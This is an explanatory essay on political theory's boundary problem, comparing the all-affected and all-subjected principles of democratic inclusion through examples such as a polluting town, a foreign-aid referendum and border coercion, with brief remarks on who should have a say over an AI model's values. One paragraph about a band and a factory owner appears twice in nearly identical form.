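# All-affected and all-subjected principles: who should have a say, and who should have one over AI values

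## The question of who should have a say, and two answers to it

Democracy is rule by the people, so any theory of it has to settle who the people are. Most democracies use a list of adult citizens, which people usually accept. Disputes arise when a decision concerns the list itself or affects people who are not on it. Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of which people a decision must include to count as democratic. The people with a right to a say in a decision are its constituency (much of the literature uses the Greek word *demos*). A say is any recognised influence on the decision, from being consulted to holding an equal vote.

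In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that nearly all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected the question of who should have a say, although it comes up constantly in practice. The philosopher Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 as an example. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on it, while only their government represented the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would call either boundary a gerrymander. Both can be sincere democrats, since they agree that there should be a vote and disagree only about who should take part in it. A similar disagreement arose on a smaller scale when Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges. Only residents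 of the city could vote, and many people thought that suburban commuters should have had a vote too.

### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

A vote cannot settle who should have a say, as Frederick Whelan, the theorist who named the boundary problem in 1983, explained. Suppose the Stockholm region holds a preliminary referendum on whether the suburbs may vote on the charge. Somebody must first decide whether the suburbs may vote in that referendum, and the decision matters because the city alone and the whole region could well give opposite answers. Holding another referendum to decide this would raise the same question about who may vote in it, and so on without end. The process stops only when somebody chooses the voters by some means other than voting.

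Whelan concluded from this regress that because democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, it "cannot be brought to bear on the logically prior matter" of who belongs to the group (quoted in Song 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*). If he is right, democratic theory cannot help the Unionist and the nationalist.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that every people must define itself, so a country that barred women or a racial group from voting might deserve criticism but would not for that reason be undemocratic. Dahl thought this absurd. He pointed out that by Schumpeter's standard Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and he argued that the American South was plainly undemocratic towards the black population it kept from the polls. If Dahl is right, the idea of democracy itself helps determine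 who belongs in the constituency.

Song builds on this by arguing that Whelan's circle is vicious only for someone who takes democracy to be only a procedure. In her view, democratic procedures also rest on values, above all equality, and those values can guide where the boundary is drawn. Arrhenius reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal. Someone who defends voting merely as a method must have a reason for using it, and they can use that reason to decide how to distribute votes. A utilitarian, for instance, would choose whichever distribution makes people best off overall. Someone who treats democracy as an ideal in its own right can make a principle of inclusion part of that ideal.

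These replies seem to answer Whelan's claim that democratic theory cannot determine who should have a say. They help less in practice, because two parties who accept different principles of inclusion still have no neutral electorate to settle their dispute.

### From a Roman maxim to a democratic principle

Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* traces the all-affected principle, the better known of the two leading principles, to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all." The maxim originally applied to narrow cases. A law Justinian issued in 531 dealt with wards who had several guardians. One guardian's consent was enough for most business, but a step that would end the guardianship needed the agreement of every guardian, because it touched them all. Similarly, people who drew water from the same aqueduct had a right to be heard in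 certain decisions about its management. In both cases the law had already settled who "all" were, so the maxim presupposed an answer to the boundary problem.

Medieval lawyers applied the maxim to public affairs and made it less strict. Requiring unanimous consent allowed any absent party, such as a man away in the Holy Land, to hold up a case indefinitely. The thirteenth-century English jurist Bracton asked only that the people affected by a matter be summoned to a hearing. In 1295 Edward I quoted the maxim to the Archbishop of Canterbury to argue that a common danger called for means provided in common.

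Dahl's 1970 version dropped the Roman precondition that a person first hold an appointment or a property right. He proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately listed its oddities. One was a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that his people should vote in United States elections, an early form of the worry that "affected" will include everyone.

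The rival principle grew out of the need to justify the government's power to command and coerce its citizens. Fung and Gray note that this need has been a central argument for citizens' political rights since Locke and Rousseau. On this view, the state owes people a part in making its rules because it can force them to comply, whether or not the rules also help or hurt them.

### The two principles as rules

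Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, states both principles with an "all and only" clause, and the clause matters. In full:

- The all-affected principle: everyone whose interests a decision affects, and no one else, has a right to a say in it.
- The all-subjected principle: everyone whom a decision binds or coerces, and no one else, has a right to a say in it.

(She lists a third candidate, which would include people who share a nation or culture, but regards it as lagging behind these two.) Each principle works as a rule that takes a decision and returns a constituency. For any decision *d*:

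- Affected(*d*) = the set of all people *x* such that *d* affects the interests of *x*
- Subjected(*d*) = the set of all people *x* such that *d* binds or coerces *x*

Both rules use facts about the decision to determine who should have a say, so they don't need an existing list of voters. This partly avoids Whelan's regress. Somebody still has to judge who is affected or bound, and a town that put that question to a vote would again have to decide who could vote.

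"All" means that no one entitled to a say may be excluded, and "only" means that no one else may be included. Many formulations, including Dahl's, contain just the first requirement, which a worldwide electorate would satisfy for every decision, however local. With the second requirement added, the rule can also shrink a constituency. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) illustrates the difference between being unaffected and affected with two cases. The school curriculum in Waco, Texas, doesn't affect Icelanders, but the hair spray the teachers there use does if it destroys the ozone layer.

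If applied strictly, the all-affected rule can require a different constituency for every decision, and both Whelan and Dahl objected that nobody could run a political system that way. Arrhenius accepts this objection to using the principle as an everyday procedure, but denies that it counts against using the principle as a standard for judging procedures, which can meet the standard more or less closely.

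The all-subjected rule has the same feature, though writers notice it less. Read literally, it gives only dentists a say in a regulation that binds only dentists. One can avoid this by applying the principle to a state's power as a whole, as Song does. Her "coercion principle" holds that people subject to a state's coercive power should have an equal say in how the state exercises it. She defines the rival principle as giving anyone whose interests a decision affects "a voice" in making it. The first definition offers an equal say over a government, while the second offers a voice in a single decision. A reader who prefers one of them may therefore be responding to the size of the say, or to what it covers, rather than to the difference between being affected and being subject.

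### Consideration, consultation and a vote

Several well-known objections to the all-affected principle depend on how much it is supposed to entitle people to. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a rejected suitor may be deeply affected by someone's choice of whom to marry but should have no say in it. Valentini accepts this and adds that the person choosing should still be sensitive to the suitor's feelings. She distinguishes who should decide from how they should decide, and she thinks affected interests are more relevant to the second question. For example, when a small committee fills a university post, it should consider the interests of the whole department, including members who are not on the committee.

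Consideration means having one's interests counted in this way. The person considered doesn't have to do anything, and may not even know that a decision is being made. Valentini uses the same example to show that consideration also has limits. The job candidates are probably the people most affected by the committee's choice. The committee should treat them fairly and professionally, but it should not otherwise try to serve their interests, because that would defeat the purpose of hiring.

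Consultation also lets people speak for themselves. The decision maker listens and then decides, much as Bracton's summons allowed. Fung and Gray count standing to speak at a city council meeting as a form of influence, along with protest marches and opinion pieces. They also mention a weaker, passive form, in which the law requires decision makers to review how their decisions affect the people concerned. Such a review is still consideration rather than a say, even though it is legally required.

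A vote guarantees a kind of influence that consultation does not. Under a test Arrhenius suggests, a person has some influence over a choice between two options, A and B, if there is a possible combination of everyone's preferences in which the group chooses A if and only if that person prefers A to B. Each voter in a majority vote passes, since the other voters might split evenly and leave the outcome to her. An equal vote gives every voter the same chance of being decisive. A person whom an official consults fails the test if the official has the last word, because the outcome then follows the official's preference in every combination. The consultation may change the official's mind, which the test does not count. Persuasion is a real kind of influence, but the official is free to ignore it.

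Once these are kept apart, the two principles are closer than their slogans suggest. A defender of the all-subjected principle can hold that a government owes outsiders serious consideration without giving them a say. Supporting the all-affected principle can also mean accepting less than a vote for outsiders. The philosopher Carol Gould, whom Fung and Gray quote, wants affected outsiders to have democratic input, "if not fully equal participation rights".

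### A town, a river and four people

Suppose a town votes on a by-law that would let its treatment works discharge waste into the river. The by-law would also ban fishing and swimming along the town's stretch of the bank, and anyone who broke the ban would be fined. The electoral roll lists the town's citizens, including those who have moved away. One of them moved abroad decades ago and has no property, family or plans in the town. Downstream, the river crosses a border, and people on the other side drink from it.

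| Person | Affected by the decision? | Subject to the decision? | On the electoral roll? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resident non-citizen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Citizen long settled abroad | No | No | Yes |
| Foreigner downstream | Yes | No | No |

The two principles give the same result for the first three people, and for two of them that result differs from the electoral roll. Song argues more generally that, by either principle, citizenship includes both too many people and too few. It includes expatriates whom the state's policies neither affect nor coerce, and leaves out resident non-citizens whom those policies do affect and coerce. Valentini was once in the second person's position. As an Italian living in the United Kingdom, she had no vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. She thinks her exclusion was troubling but doubts that either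 principle explains why.

The entries for the citizen abroad depend on the details of the story. The decision would affect her if she still owned a house on the riverbank, and the ban would bind her if she came back to fish.

The two principles give different answers only for the foreigner downstream. She may swallow more of the waste than anyone in the town, so the all-affected principle gives her a say. The all-subjected principle does not, because she is not subject to the by-law, at least on the ordinary understanding of "subject", though there are others. Arrhenius offers a harsher version of her case. The United States government plans a nuclear test and can hold it over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would kill and injure Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry all of it to Mexicans. American citizens choose the border in a referendum. If the state's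 own people are the right constituency, this result is perfectly democratic, and Arrhenius takes that as a refutation of the idea that existing borders settle who should have a say.

Arrhenius credits Ludvig Beckman with the proposal that government by the governed means government by the people whom the laws bind, and he raises a milder case against it. Swedish law on the upkeep of the nuclear plants across the water from Copenhagen does not bind Danes, though the plants could endanger them, so Arrhenius concludes that the proposal is too narrow. A defender of the all-subjected principle can answer both cases by saying that Sweden must not endanger Danes and the United States must not poison Mexicans, whoever votes on it. On this view, the foreigner downstream has a right against harm, which a town can violate even if it gives her a vote and then outvotes her. The all-affected theorist will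 reply that this right gives little protection when the people who cause the harm also judge how much of it is acceptable.

A company is in something like the town's position when it decides which principles its AI model will follow, what the model will refuse and whose interests it will weigh. The decision affects many people who never use the model and whom the company does not command. Those people have a claim to a say in the model's values if being affected is enough, but most of them appear to have no such claim if only subjection counts.

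## The all-affected principle: who counts as affected

To apply the all-affected principle, people must first know whom a decision will affect. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the most natural way to determine this is circular, and that the best way to avoid the circularity gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He accepted this consequence and still considered the principle the best basis for deciding who should vote.

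### Goodin's circle

The natural reading is that people should have a say in a decision if it actually affects their interests. Goodin's objection, which Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, quotes at length, has three steps:

1. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide.
2. What the voters decide depends on who they are.
3. So nobody can tell who should vote "until after that very decision has been decided".

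Suppose a rich country with 10 million voters is about to introduce a 1% levy on all incomes. It holds a referendum on sending the money to a poorer country with 5 million voters. If "no" wins, the money will pay for a railway at home. The citizens pay the levy either way, so the decision certainly affects them. The foreigners' situation changes only if "yes" wins. The table shows two versions. In the first, most of the foreigners want the money. In the second, most reject it because of the attached conditions, and the citizens are a little keener to send it than in the first.

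| Most foreigners | Who votes | Yes | No | Does the result change the foreigners' situation? | Did the right people vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want the money | Citizens only | 4m | 6m | No | Yes |
| Want the money | Both countries | 8.5m | 6.5m | Yes | Yes |
| Reject the money | Citizens only | 5.5m | 4.5m | Yes | No |
| Reject the money | Both countries | 6.5m | 8.5m | No | No |

When the foreigners want the money, both electorates are correct under the principle, even though they reach opposite decisions. If only the citizens vote, they decide "no", which leaves the foreigners unaffected and so seems to justify excluding them. If the two countries vote together, they decide "yes", which affects the foreigners and so seems to justify including them. When the foreigners don't want the money, neither electorate is correct. The citizens alone would impose it on people who had no vote,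 while a joint vote would reject it, leaving the foreigners unaffected and therefore not entitled to vote.

Fung agrees that the actual-effects reading may not pick out a single electorate, but denies that this makes it incoherent. He imagines two neighbouring towns whose decisions affect only their own residents. If the border moved by a few blocks, the towns might decide differently, but either border would satisfy the principle. If one town then built power plants that sent toxins into the other, the neighbours would gain a claim to influence the polluting town. Fung therefore uses the principle to adjust who is included as effects change.

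This works well for the top half of the table, where two electorates are acceptable, but it does not help with the bottom half, where no electorate is. Adjustment also comes too late for people harmed by a single irreversible decision, such as the neighbours of the first power plant. If a rich country voted "no" every year, it would never change the foreigners' situation and so would never owe them a say, however badly they needed the money.

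### A vote for everyone

Most people would say that a "no" does affect the foreigners, because it costs them money they could have had. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, the philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz (2015) makes the point with a choice between two options, one that would change only A's life and one that would change only B's. He thinks the choice affects the interests of both, whichever option wins.

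The actual-effects reading goes wrong by comparing the result with what went before. It works better to compare the options with each other. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007), suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference in value, for that person, between the possible outcomes. In symbols, for a person *x*:

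- Stake(*x*) = value to *x* of the best outcome for *x* − value to *x* of the worst outcome for *x*

On the possible-effects reading, everyone whose stake is above zero should have a say. This avoids the circularity, because the options are on the ballot before anyone votes. The foreigners get a vote on the levy whether "yes" or "no" wins. Whether a larger stake should also bring more votes is a separate question.

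But the organisers chose those options, and they could have offered the money to a different poor country, or to ten of them. People in all those countries have a stake in which proposals reach the ballot, so by the same reasoning they should have a vote on that too. Lagerspetz observes that a dollar or an hour that goes to one purpose could always have gone to another, so everyone has a possible interest in almost every decision. Goodin accepts this and concludes, in a passage Lagerspetz quotes, that ideally almost every person alive would have a vote on almost every decision made anywhere.

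Goodin concedes that nobody could run such a system and proposes looking for the closest workable approximation. Lagerspetz replies that this gives up the principle's appeal, since people adopted it to find out where the boundaries between electorates should lie. If the ideal has no boundaries but practice needs them, we need some other principle to draw them. The same problem arises for AI values. On Goodin's reading, non-users of an AI model should vote on its values, but they should also vote on every school budget in the world, so their claim to a vote doesn't depend on how much the model affects them.

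Lagerspetz doubts that Arrhenius's defence of the principle as a standard for judging procedures helps here, because using an ideal in this way requires some measure of how close each arrangement comes to it. Utilitarians have such a measure, at least in theory, in total welfare. The all-affected principle is only one requirement among several, and a bigger electorate isn't always a better approximation. If all of humanity can't vote on a village's well, it doesn't follow that the whole nation should, because the reasons against asking humanity may also apply to the nation.

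Goodin thinks that including too many people does no harm. If a decision affects only a small group, he argues, everyone else will vote more or less at random, their votes will cancel out, and the small group will decide. Lagerspetz considers a thousand affected people in an electorate with a million unaffected ones. Even if the million did vote at random, their votes would rarely cancel exactly. The difference between their votes for and against would have a standard deviation of 1,000, as large as the whole affected group. If the thousand affected people all agreed, they would win about 84% of the time. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would win only about 58% of the time.

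Lagerspetz objects that real people don't vote at random on matters that don't concern them. They vote on prejudice, mistaken ideas of their interests and what he calls nosy preferences, which are preferences about how other people live. An affected minority in a large electorate therefore governs itself only as long as the majority lets it. This is why the words "and no one else" in the principle matter, and Goodin's version in effect drops them.

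### Probable, significant and basic effects

The obvious way to keep the electorate smaller is to define "affected" more narrowly. Lagerspetz's best statement of the principle includes only people whose interests a decision is *likely* to affect *significantly*.

If "likely" takes account of how the vote will probably go, the test is circular again. Suppose polls of the citizens indicate a 95% chance that "no" will win. The levy is then unlikely to reach the foreigners, so they get no vote, and their exclusion keeps it unlikely. "Likely" could instead refer to what each option would probably do if it won. This avoids the circle and excludes people whom a decision could reach only through a freak chain of events, but it also excludes people who face a small chance of disaster. An accident at the Swedish nuclear plants across the water from Copenhagen was always improbable, yet the Danes are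 a standard example of people with a claim to be heard. One could include them by multiplying the chance of an accident by the harm it would do, but the test would then depend on how large the effect is.

A threshold of significance excludes trivial effects. In Warren's example, someone who can't get a seat at a new film because of other people's choices has no claim to a say in those choices. But small effects can add up. Suppose a factory's fumes will shorten the lives of 100 million people by an hour each, while closing it would put 500 people out of work. Losing an hour probably wouldn't pass the threshold, so the 500 workers would decide alone, even though the fumes will take more than 11,000 years of life in total. Significance is also relative. Lagerspetz notes that a loss of money that would count as serious in most settings may look minor when other people's lives are at stake.

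The threshold causes trouble within a country too. Many laws seriously affect only farmers, conscripts, the elderly or a small minority. If only those people should vote on them, existing democracies include far too many voters, and hardly anyone believes that. Lagerspetz says all citizens may vote on such laws because the government makes them in every citizen's name. That seems right, but this reason depends on citizenship and has little to do with how the law changes anyone's life.

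One could instead count only certain kinds of interest. Some such restriction is hard to avoid, since otherwise a religious fundamentalist who suffers at the thought of his neighbours' homosexual relationship would have a claim to a say in it. Fung suggests that a couple's interest in a lasting partnership is more fundamental than a third party's interest in not being offended. Lagerspetz warns that excluding such "nosy preferences" is difficult without paternalistically telling people what their real interests are. People also disagree about which interests are basic, and much of ordinary politics consists of that disagreement.

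Warren counts interests in self-development (acquiring the capabilities a person needs to realise their potential) and self-determination (governing one's own life and sharing in collective decisions). In the levy case, this gives the foreigners a strong claim if the money would pay for their schools and clinics. More strangely, the taxpayers might have less of a claim than the foreigners to decide where the money goes, because losing 1% of income, or a railway, makes little difference to a comfortable taxpayer's self-development. The objection that the money belongs to the taxpayers may be a good one, but it appeals to rights, which are not part of the all-affected principle.

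### Nozick's suitors

Nozick's rejected suitor comes from an example in which four men propose to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all five of them and to anyone else who hopes to marry one of the men. Nozick asks whether anyone would suggest that the five should vote on whom she marries. Nobody would, so the case seems to refute any version of the principle that covers every decision.

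Fung avoids it by applying the principle only to organisations, such as governments, companies and charities. The woman isn't an organisation, so the suitors have no claim. That conclusion is right, but the restriction doesn't seem to explain why. A band that picks a singer from four applicants is an organisation, and its choice may affect the applicants deeply, but they shouldn't vote on it either. Conversely, a single owner who closes the only factory in town may affect hundreds of people as much as a company could.

 

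A band that picks a singer from four applicants is an organisation, and its choice may affect the applicants deeply, but they shouldn't vote on it. But a single owner who closes the only factory in town may affect hundreds of people as much as a company could.

Warren replies that choosing whom to marry is central to the woman's self-determination, and that letting other people impose that choice on her would violate the equal moral worth that justifies democracy. More generally, on this view, the principle applies only to matters that nobody has a right to settle alone. In a later work, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin similarly holds that the principle determines who should vote on the matters we ought to settle by voting, while separate principles determine which matters those are.

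Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, adds that some options should be ruled out no matter who votes. Most would-be temporary workers might agree to give up certain rights for a better chance of admission to a rich country. Carens thinks the country would still be wrong to make that bargain, because "[d]esperate people will agree to almost anything."

How many decisions this leaves to the principle depends on how many rights people have. If people own their income as completely as Nozick believed, neither foreigners nor the taxpayer's fellow citizens have a say over the levy. Similarly, if the woman downstream has a right to clean water, the town may not poison the river with its waste, and she doesn't need a vote. If the town has a right to use the river as it likes, she has no claim to a vote. The principle matters between these extremes, for example in deciding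 how much discharge to allow below the level that endangers anyone's health. Much of ordinary regulation involves decisions like this.

The harder problem is that people also decide what rights there are. Carens points out that when Nozick's book appeared in the 1970s, the law did not let the woman marry another woman. She chose freely among four men, but within limits that a democracy had set, and those limits affected her and many other people. If everyone affected should help set such limits, then the all-affected principle governs the same rights that were supposed to restrict it. The more defensible view is that some moral rights come first, whatever anyone votes for, but then nobody can apply the principle without already having a theory of rights.

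### Being helped, and being born later

Many writers assume that only people harmed by a decision have a claim to a say in it. Lagerspetz thinks this is so clear that people usually leave it unsaid. Whelan described the principle as a way for people to protect themselves against burdens and costs, and Ben Saunders doubted that we need to give people a vote before benefiting them. In *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, Bengtson (2021) argues that they are wrong and that we should settle the question by asking why being affected should give anyone a say.

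One common reason for giving affected people a say is that they need a chance to protect their interests. This covers a wealthy person who would gain from a proposed tax deduction as well as someone who would lose from a tax rise. Another reason is that people should govern themselves. In his dissertation, *Who Should Decide?*, Bengtson imagines better-off people banning smoking to improve the health of the worst off. The ban may well benefit the smokers, and they may even agree that it does, but they don't govern themselves if the others treat their wishes as just one consideration among many.

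Bengtson seems right, and the definition of a stake also supports his view. If a person does better under one option than under another, they lose exactly as much from the worse choice as they would have gained from the better one. Whether the foreigners stand to gain from "yes" or to lose from "no" is therefore only a matter of description. Counting only harms would require comparing each result with the status quo again, and that comparison produced Goodin's circle. So immigrants who would benefit from admission to a country would have a claim to a say in its admissions policy.

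Future people cannot vote, so if today's decisions affect them, the all-affected principle requires something impossible. Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects that people who don't yet exist cannot hold a representative to account. He also rejects including only those affected people who can be included, since this could bias the decision against the people it affects most. He argues instead that political decisions hardly affect distant future people at all.

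Tännsjö's argument relies on an observation by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A major policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so after about three centuries nobody alive would have been born under the alternative policy. These people would not have been better off without the policy, since they would never have lived. Those who would have been born under the alternative never exist, and Tännsjö finds it hard to see how that affects them. People in both groups exist under only one policy, so we cannot calculate their stakes by comparing how they fare under each.

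The usual response is that careless disposal of nuclear waste harms future people, whoever they turn out to be. Tännsjö agrees that careless disposal is wrong. But if their lives are worth living, he says, each of them has reason to be glad that we disposed of the waste as we did, so damage to their interests cannot be what makes it wrong. He thinks present voters should look for the morally right policy, using democracy to find correct answers rather than to add up interests.

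Even if Tännsjö's argument is correct, he grants that it doesn't cover the people for whom the problem is most pressing: our children, grandchildren and perhaps one or two generations more. He relies on us to look after them out of ordinary concern for our descendants. But our concern doesn't give them a say, and opponents of women's suffrage also claimed that husbands could be trusted with their wives' interests.

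One can avoid Tännsjö's conclusion by holding that people benefit from being brought into existence with a good life. Tännsjö considers what would follow if one policy produced ten billion very happy people and another produced eleven billion different people whose lives were barely worth living. If each possible person has one vote, cast by a representative, the second policy wins. If votes are proportional to stakes, the first wins, but a large enough population with lives barely worth living would still outvote the very happy people. Tännsjö, a utilitarian, could accept that result, but he doubts that many others would.

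Lagerspetz excludes future people because they cannot act politically now. Bengtson argues in his dissertation that the principle covers even the dead, if decisions can affect their interests or legal position. For example, Steve Jobs received 141 patents after his death, so a change in patent law could affect him. Bengtson notes that a will could contain voting instructions, and that a third of the legislature could have the power to delay laws that conflict with the wishes of the dead. He is working out what the principle implies, and many readers will take this implication as a reason to reject the principle.

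### Why being affected should give anyone a say

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, ask why the fact that a decision affects someone should entitle them to take part in it. They find three answers in the literature, which Bengtson's dissertation sets out as premises:

- Interest protection: a person whose interests a decision affects has the opportunity to protect them if and only if she takes part, and she is entitled to that opportunity.
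- Self-government: a person whose interests a decision affects is self-governing if and only if she takes part, and she is entitled to be self-governing.
- Welfare: when a decision affects a person's interests, total welfare is at its highest if and only if she takes part, and we should maximise welfare.

They conclude that all three fail. Bengtson explains the case against self-government in most detail. Someone who votes with no intention of abiding by the result doesn't govern himself by voting. Taking part can even reduce a person's control over her own life, as the philosopher Daniel Viehoff argued. Suppose a hundred neighbours each decide what to plant in their own gardens, and then agree to settle all the planting by majority vote. Each gains a hundredth of the control over ninety-nine other gardens and loses nearly all control over her own. The neighbours' self-government as a group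 doesn't show why each of them should have a vote, because the group would still govern itself if one of them had none.

The "if and only if" in the other two arguments is just as hard to defend. A foreigner may protect her interests through a court or a treaty without voting in the referendum, and one vote among 15 million protects those interests very little. Adding one more voter rarely changes the result, and when it does, the new result may reduce welfare.

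These objections all depend on what including one particular person would achieve. A defender of the principle can fairly resist that test as too demanding. Keeping a single black voter off the rolls in the American South would probably have changed no policy, whereas keeping nearly all of them off changed many. Protecting people's interests therefore seems a good reason to include groups. It doesn't show why every member should have a vote, since a group could protect its interests with most of its members voting. The natural reply is that leaving some of them out would be unfair.

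Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen also reject fairness, one of two substitutes they consider, partly because it requires treating people with equal claims alike but doesn't determine who has a claim. The other substitute is that democracy is part of what it means for people to relate to one another as equals. Bengtson favours this account of democracy's value in his dissertation, but it doesn't support the all-affected principle. He would exclude future people, even though today's climate policy will affect them, because they don't stand in the right social relationship to present voters. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen recommend that people either withhold belief in the principle or look for a reason for it that nobody has yet identified.

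### What Warren and Fung defend

Warren justifies the all-affected principle by arguing that everyone has an equal moral entitlement to develop and govern their own life, that people depend on one another to do so, and that social justice requires that they have some influence over the collective decisions on which this depends. The more a decision affects these interests, the stronger a person's claim to influence it. He denies that the principle leads to a worldwide electorate, because that would follow only if every effect entitled people to an equal vote. People can also exert influence through public argument, protest, lawsuits, advocacy groups and the freedom to leave, and they can do so across borders and in proportion to what is at stake for them.

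Warren therefore separates equality from equity. He argues that states should distribute votes and basic rights equally, while other opportunities for influence should follow need. Parents, for instance, have more say than other citizens in how a school runs, through parent-teacher associations. Vancouver's health authority sets up groups of patients with complex diabetes to help shape its services. If no institution is responsible for an effect, as was long the case with climate change, Warren sees that as a reason to create one.

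This version largely avoids the objection about single votes, since someone who sues or organises a protest may achieve something that one more ballot would not. But Warren leaves national electorates much as they are, so his version doesn't settle who should vote, which is the question Goodin wanted the principle to answer. It also relies on people being free to speak and organise, and many affected outsiders live under governments that don't allow this. Warren acknowledges that consultations open to anyone tend to favour well-organised and well-funded groups.

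In Fung's version of the principle, people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. So everyone belongs to many overlapping constituencies, which change as organisations change. This is a reasonable account of demands that people actually make. Fung cites a study in which Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues asked leaders of international charities whom they should answer to. The leaders included the people their programmes serve among those they should answer to, but mainly named their donors and boards when asked whom they did answer to.

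Few people could keep track of every organisation that affects them, so Fung counts four kinds of influence and requires only one. Workers, for example, can influence their wages by bargaining with their employer or by electing politicians who raise the minimum wage. They can also have influence without acting, if generous welfare makes them less dependent on the job or local custom favours good pay. Fung even suggests that the singer Bono's campaigning gave Africans with AIDS some influence over foreign aid.

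Including this passive influence makes the principle much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A worker who benefits from a custom of good pay has no way to defend it if it starts to fade, so she has something closer to consideration than to a say. Fung admits that people who value the principle because they care about autonomy may resist this part of his account, and he accepts that any set of institutions must leave substantial room for active influence. But he doesn't say how much, and without an answer an organisation could claim to satisfy the principle without ever listening to anyone.

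Despite his criticisms, Lagerspetz thinks a weaker principle is plausible. If an organisation's decisions significantly affect someone's life, that person normally has a right to be heard, which may mean a right to receive information, be consulted, complain or appeal. This avoids several of the problems with votes. Hearing one more person does not dilute anybody else's vote or put a minority at the mercy of outsiders, and a single person can make a difference by telling the decision maker something new. The woman downstream would have a right to put her case to the town. The town's voters could still decide against her, and Lagerspetz thinks the harm to her does not by itself show that she should be one of them.

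## The all-subjected principle: who counts as subject to a rule

A government gives orders to far fewer people than it affects, so the all-subjected principle seems to produce a constituency of manageable size. Whether it does depends on the meaning of "subject", which writers use for three different relations between a person and a rule-maker. Each relation produces a different constituency.

### Coerced, commanded or dominated

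On the coercion reading, a person is subject to the swimming ban in the town's by-law if the town makes her stay out of the water by force or the threat of a penalty. Her claim to a say comes from the fine, so she would lose that claim if the town kept the ban but dropped the fine.

On the authority reading, a person is subject to the ban if the town claims that its by-law gives her a duty to stay out of the water, whether or not she faces a fine. Most people obey most laws without thinking about the penalty, so this reading fits much of ordinary legal life better.

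On the domination reading, a person is subject to the town's power if it could interfere with her at will and she has no control over whether it does. This reading draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. A resident with no vote was likewise subject to the town even before it passed the by-law banning swimming, because it could have passed it whenever it liked.

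All three readings include the town's residents, citizen or not, but they differ on outsiders. The town does not coerce the woman downstream or claim authority over her, but it may still dominate her if it can pollute her drinking water whenever it likes. If her own government could stop the town, by treaty or retaliation, the town would no longer be able to interfere at will.

So on the domination reading, her claim depends on how well someone else protects her. People under weak governments would have claims to a say in many foreign states, and would lose them as their own governments grew stronger. Supporters of Pettit's view can accept this, because they want people to be free from domination and a vote abroad is only one way to do that. (Pettit himself would give political rights to a state's more or less settled residents.) But domination is an odd test of whether someone is subject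 to a *rule*, since a state can dominate people without ever making a rule for them. The test gives the woman downstream a say for much the same reason as the all-affected principle does.

### Whether a border coerces the people outside it

The coercion reading may also admit many outsiders. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, argues that foreigners have a right to take part in making a country's border laws, and defends the argument against his former teacher David Miller. In outline:

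1. A law coerces people if it credibly threatens to punish them or authorises officials to use force against them.
2. Coercion invades people's autonomy, so the state owes them a justification.
3. For the law to be democratically legitimate, that justification must include a right to take part in making it.
4. Border laws threaten foreigners with punishment, and authorise force against them, if they enter without permission.
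5. So border laws are democratically legitimate only if foreigners have a right to take part in making them.

This applies even if no border guard touches a foreigner. Abizadeh distinguishes the use of force from laws that authorise or threaten it. Canada's criminal code, for example, lets officers use as much force as they need to enforce the law, and it threatens murderers with life in prison. On his account, both provisions coerce even people who never meet a police officer, because officers stand ready to use force and the threat puts pressure on people's choices.

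Miller replies, as Abizadeh reports him, that preventing people from acting differs from compelling them to act. A tax law compels people because paying is the only lawful option, while a border closes off one country and leaves them free to go elsewhere. Miller holds that preventive laws don't coerce people or reduce their autonomy as long as a good enough range of options remains, so the state doesn't owe a democratic justification to the people these laws stop. In his example, Jane tells Peter that she won't join him for dinner if he chooses a particular Thai restaurant, which rules out an option without coercing him.

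Abizadeh answers that the example leaves out force. If Jane credibly threatened to kill Peter or lock him up for going to the Thai restaurant, she would plainly be coercing him, even though he could still eat anywhere else in town. Abizadeh adds the case of a servant who has plenty of options and no wish to leave her enlightened master, but he would beat her if she tried. Both cases suggest that autonomy requires independence from other people's threats as well as a good range of options. Jane's original threat is closer to what an AI model does when it refuses a request, since she only withholds something.

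He also thinks Miller's view exempts too much. On that view, laws against murder, theft and trespass are only preventive, so a government could make most of its criminal law without involving the people who must obey it. Someone who obeys a preventive law avoids the punishment, but she was still threatened with it, and the threat may be why she obeyed. Miller once made this point himself against the economist Friedrich Hayek, writing that the most straightforward evidence of coercion is that "my behaviour has been altered by the threat".

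The example of the armed Jane seems decisive against Miller's claim that prevention coerces people only when it leaves them too few options. But Abizadeh's argument then seems to give foreigners a say in a country's whole criminal law, not only its border policy. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, points out that the American law against theft threatens to punish anyone who steals on American territory, and that it applies to her all the time, wherever she is. Abizadeh can't exclude her because she is very unlikely to steal anything there, since he holds that the law against murder coerces him, however remote the chance that he will ever want to kill anyone. Replying that the theft law threatens her only if she first chooses to travel would again rely on the argument that she can avoid the punishment.

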